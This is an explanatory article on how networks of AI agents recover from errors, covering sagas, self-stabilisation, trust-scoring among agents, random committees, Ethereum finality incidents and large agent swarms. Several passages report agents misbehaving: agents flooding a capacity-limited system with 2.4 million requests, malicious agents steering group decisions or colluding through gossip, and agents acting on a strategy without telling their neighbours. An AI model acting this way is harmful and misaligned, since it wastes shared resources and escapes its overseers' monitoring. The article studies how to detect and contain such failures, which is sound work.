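Rolling back an agent's records doesn't reverse actions such as sending money or deleting messages, as *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out. Its framework searches backwards through an agent's steps for the last stretch that was still on course, but finding that stretch doesn't recover money the agent has already sent.

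For actions like these, engineers use sagas, which came out of database research in the 1980s. A saga divides a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating action. To sell a ticket, a ticket site reserves the seat, charges the customer's card and emails the ticket. If the email fails, the site refunds the card and then releases the seat. These compensating actions don't restore the earlier state exactly, since another customer may have seen the seat marked as sold and left.

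It makes sense to end with the step that is hardest to compensate for. Designers should probably also write the compensating actions in advance, because an agent that has just misjudged a situation is a poor choice to work out the fix.

Autonomic computing, which aims to make systems manage themselves, organises such repairs as a loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, with a shared store of knowledge. Suppose errors on the ticket site rise from 1% to 8% of requests. Monitoring records the rise, and analysis shows that it affects only servers running release 41. The plan is to return to release 40, starting with one server. After executing the plan, the loop checks whether errors have fallen. But a wrong performance time doesn't produce an error message, so this loop would never detect C's mistake.

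### What a restart clears

The state that a fault can corrupt is a single number in each of Dijkstra's servers, but a learned agent has much more state, stored in several places.

| Where the error is | Example | Does restarting the agent remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Context, the text that the model is currently reading | A wrong conclusion from earlier in a conversation | Yes, unless the agent reloads the conversation |
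| Stored memory | C's saved note that the site uses local time | No |
| Shared files | D's test and E's documentation | No |
| Instructions | The outdated line that started the problem | No, C reads it again |
| Weights, the model's trained parameters | A tendency to misread a date format | No |

Interactions with a language model don't change its weights, though external memory may keep a record of them (*Agent Identity Evals*, 2025). A conversation therefore can't corrupt the weights, but later training on the agents' own records could.

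Self-stabilisation assumes that the program is intact. A learned agent's weights and instructions serve as its program, so the theory does not cover C's outdated line. The boundary between program and state is also less clear than in ordinary software, because a sentence in a shared file can change how an agent behaves.

Even a successful restart may not last. If C restarts with corrected instructions while D, E and F still believe the local-time claim, C may adopt it again. Xie and colleagues measured a passing rate of 0.37 when all agents could read one another. At that rate, C has a 1 − 0.63³ ≈ 75% chance of adopting the claim again in the first round.

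Ordinary networks can have the same problem. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* describes a network whose members choose the lowest-numbered member as the root of a tree. Each member adopts the lowest-numbered root that a neighbour reports, and records its distance from the root as that neighbour's distance plus one. Suppose a fault makes members 1 and 2 record a nonexistent member 0 as their root. Each keeps reporting this root to the other, so the false root persists while the recorded distance grows without limit.

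The solution is to reject any root further away than the network is wide. In a network of seven, for example, no real root can be more than six hops away. The ticket agents could do something similar by recording how many agents have passed on a claim since anyone last checked it with the theatre, and dropping it after six. They would have to recognise the claim even when someone rewords it, which is much harder than comparing numbers.

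An agent's memory can also settle into a corrupted state by itself. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) studies an agent that grades its own answers, saves those it considers correct and consults them later. With a clean memory, 32% of its answers were wrong. The agent accepted 90% of its right answers but also 76% of its wrong ones. Of the answers it saves at first, the share that are wrong is therefore

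0.32 × 0.76 / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.90) ≈ 28%.

These wrong answers cause further mistakes, some of which also enter the memory. The study's model predicts that the share of wrong answers will settle at 45%, and the measured share was 42%. By the same calculation, emptying the memory would help only until it filled again. If the agent accepted 20% of its wrong answers, the share would settle at about 11%, so better grading would help more than repeatedly emptying the memory.

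### Errors that agents correct unaided

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined how often agents correct their own errors when nobody points them out. They collected 1,259 records of single agents using websites and desktop programs, and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every one.

The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in a set of desktop and browser tasks, and from 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, but the slowest took 78 steps in the first set and 48 in the second. On tasks where all three models tested on the first set made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of them and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. Later models may well do better.

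Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Agents probably recover from errors and complete tasks more often when the tasks are easy, so recovery may not explain the whole difference.

After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from the first recovery. Another explanation is that some types of error are easy to correct every time.

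Researchers have trained a program to predict, from the last five steps, whether an agent would recover. It identified 59–75% of the errors that the agents didn't correct, depending on the model. Nobody has yet tested whether intervening based on these predictions helps agents complete more tasks.

In these tasks, the screen often shows that something has gone wrong. One agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake a step later and went back to the airline's site. C gets no such sign about the performance times, so the 54.8% is probably too optimistic for C's kind of error.

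### Going back to the original problem

Bu and colleagues provide evidence on errors without such signs. Their inspector corrected far more errors when it could see the original problem. In their main experiment, they gave this access to the working agents instead. Four agents in turn extracted the numbers from an arithmetic problem, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. Each normally saw only the previous agent's output. Bu and colleagues again inserted a wrong number at the first stage, then varied how many of the three later agents could see the original problem, from none to all.

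The table gives accuracy with the fault as a share of the same team's accuracy without it.

| Model | No later agent sees the problem | All three see it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 71% |
| Phi-4 | 23% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 96% |

We can learn little from the Llama result, because that team solved only 20% of the problems even without a fault, and the fault did no detectable harm. The improvement is large for the other three models. Bu and colleagues call the underlying property re-derivability, meaning the share of what an agent needs that it can work out again from the original problem.

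The extra length of the prompts doesn't explain the improvement. When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, the figure for Qwen3-14B fell to 22%, and it rose as they revealed more words. Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the first agent after the fault. Doing only that raised the figure from 37% to 76% and added about 60 tokens per problem.

Also showing agents all the earlier messages did not help, and with Llama it lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. The history contains the fault, so it gives agents no independent way to correct the error. In teams with no fault to find, adding an inspector that had not been given the problem lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama.

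The experiment used small open-weight models, one kind of fault and problems with checkable answers. Still, its results support having C, on the ticket site, get the performance times from the theatre after a restart, not from a summary of what the agents said before. This works only if the theatre's calendar is right.

### A loop modelled on the immune system

Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, built the autonomic loop into each agent of a network and used it to judge the other agents:

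1. Monitor: A trained program turns each interaction with another agent into three numbers. These measure signs of normal behaviour (S), of unexpected trouble such as nonsensical output (D), and of known attacks (P).
2. Analyse: The agent adds up these numbers over several interactions. Once the total is large enough, it calculates a threat score of (D + P − S) / (D + P + S), with adjustable weights for the three kinds of sign.
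3. Plan: The agent chooses the most useful action, after subtracting a penalty for dealing with a threatening agent it doesn't trust.
4. Execute: The agent acts and then updates its trust in the other agent.

The method imitates dendritic cells, which gather signals before alerting the immune system. With equal weights, totals of S = 6, D = 3 and P = 1 give a score of −0.2, which counts as safe, while S = 2, D = 5 and P = 3 give 0.6, which counts as dangerous. Each agent also occasionally swaps its trust scores with a randomly chosen agent and averages the two sets, a kind of exchange engineers call gossip.

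To test the framework, Darabi and colleagues randomly altered 20% of an agent's messages, for example by swapping words or adding a "not". The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

| System | Performance lost | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Darabi and colleagues' framework | 4.8% | 93.4% |
| H-MAS | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| AutoAgents | 29.1% | 12.5% |
| MAPPO | 62.1% | 0% |
| MADDPG | 65.0% | 0% |

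None of the other four systems was designed to recover from faults, and the last two are methods for training agents by trial and error. A team with a simple reviewer would have been a more informative comparison.

Another test of the trust system put one malicious agent in the network. The full framework identified that agent in 94% of runs, and the agent steered the group's decisions in 1.5%. Without gossip, these figures were 73% and 15.2%, and without any trust scores they were 18% and 65.4%.

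The results from a cooking game the agents played together are harder to trust. Nearly all the scores for ordinary teams with a faulty agent are exactly 0.6 or 0.7 times the same teams' scores without one. Real measurements would vary more, so these look like estimates.

Darabi and colleagues acknowledge that old evidence never expires. Suppose A has assessed F 1,000 times and trusts it at 0.95. If F then turns malicious, it takes at least 900 bad assessments in a row before A's trust in F falls below 0.5. A repaired agent with a long bad record would regain trust just as slowly.

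They also leave collusion among malicious agents to future work. Gossip looks vulnerable to collusion because agents average one another's scores into their own without filtering them. If A trusts B at 0.9 and a liar reports a score of 0 for B, A's trust in B drops to 0.45 in one exchange.

The framework also isn't fully decentralised, since a central server combines what the agents learn about recognising trouble. The agents learn this partly by treating an interaction as abnormal if it sharply lowers trust, especially when other agents agree. If most of the ticket agents came to distrust B for its objections, the program might learn to treat correct objections as a danger sign. The loop also mainly isolates suspicious agents, so it would not remove the outdated line from C's instructions.

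### Has anyone proved self-stabilisation for learned agents?

Nobody appears to have proved that a network of learned agents is self-stabilising. Darabi and colleagues argue that gossip makes the agents' trust scores converge, but they can converge on a wrong score as easily as on a right one. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) sketches conditions under which an agent's state would settle near a fixed point, but does not claim that this happens in real systems. Checking the conditions requires knowing every state an agent can be in and how it moves between them, and the study had access to neither.

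Language models usually have some randomness in their output, so probabilistic self-stabilisation may suit them better than the ordinary kind. It is a weaker guarantee, under which the system reaches correct behaviour with probability 1. *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (2007) compares the two. Suppose a network has at least a 1% chance of returning to a correct state in every round. The chance that it is still wrong after 500 rounds is then less than 0.7%. But a proof would have to show that the chance is at least 1% for every possible combination of contexts, memories and files, including ones full of persuasive false claims.

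Closure, the property that a correct network stays correct, may be even harder to prove. If a correct network has a 0.1% chance of going wrong in each round and a wrong one has a 1% chance of recovering, the network will be correct about 91% of the time over the long run but will never stay correct permanently.

Designers can still prove recovery for the parts of the network that run as ordinary code. The ticket agents could keep their membership list, votes and release numbers in a self-stabilising protocol. After a botched update, all seven servers would then return to the same release, even if two of them sent false messages. That release could still contain a fault, such as storing performance times in local time.

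## What changes with thousands of agents?

The seven ticket servers can run an agreement protocol cheaply because they have few messages to exchange. In a normal PBFT decision, the leader sends its proposal to the n − 1 other members, each of those sends a prepare message to n − 1 members, and all n members send a commit message to n − 1 others. The total is

(n − 1) + (n − 1)² + n(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1).

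Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which agents score and filter their neighbours' answers, needs n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents over T rounds. Each agent makes one call for its first answer and two more in every round.

| Members | PBFT messages per decision | SAC model calls for six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 52 |
| 7 | 84 | 91 |
| 100 | 19,800 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 1,998,000 | 13,000 |

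Model calls are more expensive overall than messages, although there are fewer of them. In a PBFT network of 1,000 members, each member sends and receives about 2,000 short messages, which ordinary code can handle, and HotStuff needs far fewer. At one cent per model call, SAC costs $130 per question, while asking every agent once costs $10.

The calls also get longer. As Lee and colleagues note, token use grows with the number of neighbours, because each scoring prompt contains all the neighbours' answers. Suppose an answer takes 300 tokens. If all 1,000 agents are linked to each other, one scoring prompt holds about 300,000 tokens, and six rounds of scoring use about 1.8 billion. If each agent has ten neighbours, the total falls to about 18 million, but SAC can then allow for at most nine faulty neighbours.

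Delays also become more common as the number of agents grows. Suppose 1% of model calls stall for ten minutes. If every agent has to finish before the next round starts, stalls delay about 7% of rounds in a group of seven and almost every round in a group of 1,000. PBFT avoids this because it needs answers from only about two thirds of the members.

### Random committees

A large network can let a randomly chosen committee decide for everyone. In a network of 1,000 members, a committee of 100 needs 19,800 PBFT messages to reach a decision and 900 more to tell the other members. That total is about 1% of the messages needed to run PBFT across the full network.

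The committee adds a risk that the full network doesn't have. Suppose 20% of a very large population is faulty. That is safely below one third, but chance may put too many faulty agents on the committee. A committee of 100 can tolerate 33 of them. The chance that it has exactly k is

C(100, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 100. Adding this up for every k from 34 to 100 gives about 0.074%.

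| Committee size | Faulty members it can tolerate | Chance of having more | PBFT messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 12% | 180 |
| 25 | 8 | 4.7% | 1,200 |
| 50 | 16 | 1.4% | 4,900 |
| 100 | 33 | 1 in 1,400 | 19,800 |
| 200 | 66 | 1 in 190,000 | 79,600 |
| 400 | 133 | 1 in 5.6 billion | 319,200 |

A 1-in-1,400 chance of drawing a bad committee is too high for a network that makes many decisions. If the network draws a new committee of 100 for each of 1,000 decisions, the chance that at least one is bad is about 52%. With committees of 200, it is about 0.5%.

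The figures also depend heavily on the share of faulty agents. If 30% of agents are faulty, a committee of 100 has too many faulty members 22% of the time, and even a committee of 400 does about 7% of the time. The draw must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows the committee in advance can target its members.

### When the committee shares a model

The calculation assumes that a fixed 20% of agents are faulty and that each committee seat is an independent draw. With learned agents, the faulty share changes from question to question. If every agent runs on the same model, and that model gets 20% of questions wrong, a committee of any size fails 20% of the time.

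A larger random committee can even do worse than a smaller one, because it resembles the population more closely, which helps only if most of the population is right. Suppose 70% of the agents run on one model, and these agents approve a bad change while the rest reject it. A committee of 100 needs 67 votes to pass the change, and it includes at least 67 of these agents about 78% of the time. A committee of 400 needs 267 votes and includes enough of them about 93% of the time.

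Copies of a model can behave very similarly. In an experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents managing job queues for a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, draws a similar conclusion from cases in which groups of agents misbehaved. If something in a situation leads one copy of a model astray, it is likely to lead the other copies astray too. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. The correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured suggest that using a different family may not help much on its own.

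### Clusters and gossip

Dividing the network into clusters also saves messages. Suppose 1,000 agents form 100 clusters of ten. Each cluster makes its own decision with 180 PBFT messages, and 100 representatives then reach agreement with another 19,800. The total is 37,800 messages instead of two million.

Dividing the network into clusters helps an attacker who can choose where to place its agents. A cluster of ten can't tolerate four liars, and the council of representatives can't tolerate 34 bad clusters, so the attacker needs only 4 × 34 = 136 agents, compared with 334 in the undivided network. Assigning agents to clusters at random removes much of this advantage. If 20% of agents are liars, about 12 of the 100 clusters will have four or more, which the council can tolerate. A representative can also misreport its cluster's decision, unless the council requires signatures from seven of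 the cluster's members.

Gossip spreads a message without any fixed structure. In each round, every agent that has the message passes it to one randomly chosen agent. The number of agents with the message nearly doubles each round at first, but the last few take longer to reach. Reaching all n agents takes about log₂ n + ln n rounds, which is 17 for 1,000 agents and 34 for a million.

But gossip only delivers messages without deciding anything, and a false claim spreads as fast as a true one. Learned agents may also reword what they pass on. If each retelling has a 1% chance of changing the meaning, a message retold by 17 agents has about a 16% chance of being wrong. Agents can avoid this by forwarding the original text with its signature.

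### How Ethereum reaches agreement

The Ethereum blockchain uses random committees and gossip on a much larger scale than any network of learned agents. Its validators put up a deposit and vote on which transactions the chain contains. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, there were more than 560,000 of them in May 2023. A PBFT decision among that many validators would take more than 600 billion messages.

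Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds, and in each slot one validator proposes a block of transactions. Thirty-two slots make an epoch, which lasts 6.4 minutes. A random shuffle assigns every validator one slot per epoch to vote in. With 560,000 validators, about 17,500 vote in each slot. They vote in committees, and some members combine their committee's votes before they spread through the network by gossip. A block becomes final, meaning the network should never reverse it, once validators with at least two thirds of all deposits have backed it.

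The network has no central node, but its many validators are not fully independent of each other. One operator can run thousands of validators, and all validators rely on a few programs, called clients, that carry out Ethereum's rules. Separate teams write these clients from one specification, much as in N-version programming.

Prysm, one of these clients, gives two thresholds for how common a client can safely be. If a client with more than a third of the network fails, the other validators can't reach the two thirds needed to finalise blocks, so finalisation stops. If a client with more than two thirds has a bug, its validators can finalise an invalid chain by themselves.

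Networks of learned agents could set a similar limit on each model. For the seven ticket agents, the limit would be two agents per model, which requires at least four models. A mistake that only one model makes could not pass a bad change or block a good one, as long as the other five agents vote correctly. Unlike the ticket site, Ethereum has a specification that defines which blocks are valid, so engineers can show that a client is wrong.

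### Penalties for failing together

Ethereum also gives operators a financial reason to avoid the most popular client. A validator that signs contradictory votes loses part of its deposit, and it loses more if many others do the same within about five weeks. The additional fraction lost is roughly three times the offenders' share of all deposits. If they hold 1%, each loses about another 3% of its own deposit, and if they hold a third, each loses everything. Basis Desk's *Why Client Diversity Matters in Ethereum Staking* (2026) therefore warns that validators on a faulty majority client could lose their whole deposit.

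Unlike ordinary deposits, this penalty makes shared errors cost more than isolated ones. But it requires two contradictory signatures as proof, so the ticket agents couldn't use it against an honest misjudgement like C's.

Validators that go offline face a different mechanism, the inactivity leak. It starts when more than four epochs pass without finality, and it shrinks the deposits of absent validators at a growing rate until the active ones hold two thirds of all deposits again. If validators with 40% of deposits disappear, the absent deposits must shrink from 40 to 30 before the remaining 60 make up two thirds, because 60 / (60 + 30) = 2/3. At Ethereum's current settings, this takes about two weeks.

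The leak restores liveness at some risk to safety, because validators can't tell whether the missing members have crashed or are on the other side of a broken connection. If the network split into two equal halves, each half would shrink the other's deposits on its own copy of the chain, and after about three weeks the two copies could finalise different transactions. The leak starts slowly to give people time to repair the connection before that happens.

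### Two evenings in May 2023

Ethereum stopped finalising blocks on 11 May 2023 and again on 12 May. The post-mortem from Prysm, an Ethereum client, traces both incidents to valid votes that pointed to an old block. Some clients, including Lighthouse, send such votes when a companion program on the same machine stops responding. To check each vote, Prysm had to rebuild an earlier state of the chain. The cache meant to prevent repeated work filled up, so Prysm kept rebuilding the same states until it could no longer serve its validators. *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality* (Thiery, 2023) names Teku as another client that had trouble with the old votes.

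On the first evening, the share of Ethereum validators taking part fell to 40%, and finality returned after 25 minutes. On the second, participation fell to 30.7%, the lowest it had ever been, and finality took about an hour to return. Nobody intervened either time. Lighthouse ignored the old votes and kept working, which helped the chain recover.

The second incident also set off an inactivity leak, the first on Ethereum's main network according to EtherWorld. Finality returned because enough validators came back. The leak's penalties can't have restored it, because they came to only an estimated 28 ether (Ethereum's currency), while deposits totalled about 18 million. Prysm's engineers list among their lessons that the penalties work, which is true in the sense that the network applied them.

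People still had to remove the cause, because the first automatic recovery had left it in place and the problem returned the next evening. Prysm's engineers released a version that checks votes against the current state and ignores most of the old ones. They point out that Lighthouse's approach of ignoring old votes worked because the network hadn't split. In a split network, it would have made the correct chain harder to find.

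A related bug hit nearly all Prysm machines on 4 December 2025. Participation fell to 75%, and 248 of 1,344 blocks were missed over about four and a half hours. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) reports that the share of missed slots peaked above 30%, but the network never stopped finalising. The failed validators held less than a third of the deposits, so the others still had a quorum.

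This time, recovery depended on people. Nearly two hours after the trouble began, Prysm's engineers told operators to turn on a setting that avoided the problem, and participation was above 95% again less than three hours later. According to the post-mortem, Lighthouse may now run more than 56% of the network. If operators left Prysm for Lighthouse because of the bug, each reduced their own risk but moved Lighthouse's share closer to the two-thirds threshold.

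### Learned agents in larger networks

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can solve standard distributed computing problems when each agent can message only its neighbours. The main tests used networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents, and a run counted as a success only if all the agents' final answers together formed a valid solution. The table shows the share of successful runs.

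| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on 0 or 1 | 100% | 99% | 85% |
| Choose exactly one leader | 96% | 89% | 69% |
| Join a group that contains none of your neighbours | 58% | 62% | 32% |
| Form pairs until no more are possible | 55% | 75% | 36% |
| Choose coordinators so that every link has one, with none to spare | 40% | 73% | 16% |

The agents were much better at agreeing on 0 or 1 than the agents in Berdoz and colleagues' number game were at agreeing on a number. The agents choosing 0 or 1 had only two options, and a program ended their discussion after a fixed number of rounds, so they didn't have to judge when to stop.

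Grötschla and colleagues also ran networks of 20 to 100 agents, using only Gemini 2.0 Flash. The success rate fell steadily with size and was close to zero at 100 agents on all five tasks. The strict scoring probably explains part of this. If each agent independently gets its part right 97% of the time, a network of 16 succeeds in 61% of runs and a network of 100 in 5%. The model was also small and dated from early 2025, so the result can't show at what network size current models would fail.

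The logs show problems that better individual answers might not solve. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents generally accepted what their neighbours told them, including false statements about the network's shape.

AgentsNet is strongly decentralised, since the agents had no shared store and each saw only its neighbours' messages. But a program synchronised the rounds and gave every agent the network's size, and no agent was deliberately faulty.

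Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports on a larger population of 1,000 agents that chose between two meaningless options. The agents came to agree although nobody told them to or rewarded them for it. Such agreement would be useful for picking a restart hour, when any hour will do, but dangerous among reviewers, whose judgements need to be independent.

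The swarms that built a computer game for Anthropic had a shared forum and code repository but could organise themselves. As they grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller share of the agents' changes made it into the final program, and the fall was steepest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Giving some swarms a "CEO" agent to assign the work made little difference. Paliskara and colleagues also found that teams of agents serving different users tended to stall as they grew.

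Adding agents causes less trouble when they don't depend on one another's work. In another Anthropic experiment, a swarm of 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws, discussed their findings on a forum and reviewed one another's reports. The swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents had to search, and when those are excluded, the two methods were about equally efficient. The swarm chose its own targets, but a separate arbiter agent decided which reports were valid.

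### A thousand agents and one leader

The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem are the most ambitious results from large teams of agents. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an 11-day run that produced 13 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. One researcher directed dozens of agents, which coordinated through a platform called Prove2Me. The platform recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which still needed a proof. Earlier attempts without it failed because the agents lost track of the project.

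The later team of 1,000 agents worked without the platform or a researcher to steer it. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, it finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one seventh as long. But it started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 results from the first run. It also used a newer model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the additional agents helped.

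This team was large but not very decentralised. One agent was the lead, and the other 999 were helpers told to expect work from it. All of them claimed tasks and shared notes in one database, submitted proofs to one repository and reached both through one gateway. But each agent had a separate virtual machine, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had stopped or restarted when memory, storage or processing power ran out.

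The agents also didn't need to vote on whether a proof was right, because Lean could check it. Even if a thousand agents share a mistaken belief, they can't get a false proof past a sound checker. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can divide up a huge task, but weak evidence about how they would handle errors that no program can detect.

Business teams seem to be moving away from full decentralisation. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes the experience of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Groups of many agents writing code at the same time are still rare, because the agents make conflicting choices about style and unusual cases. In the arrangements that work, several agents contribute ideas and checks, but only one at a time makes changes.
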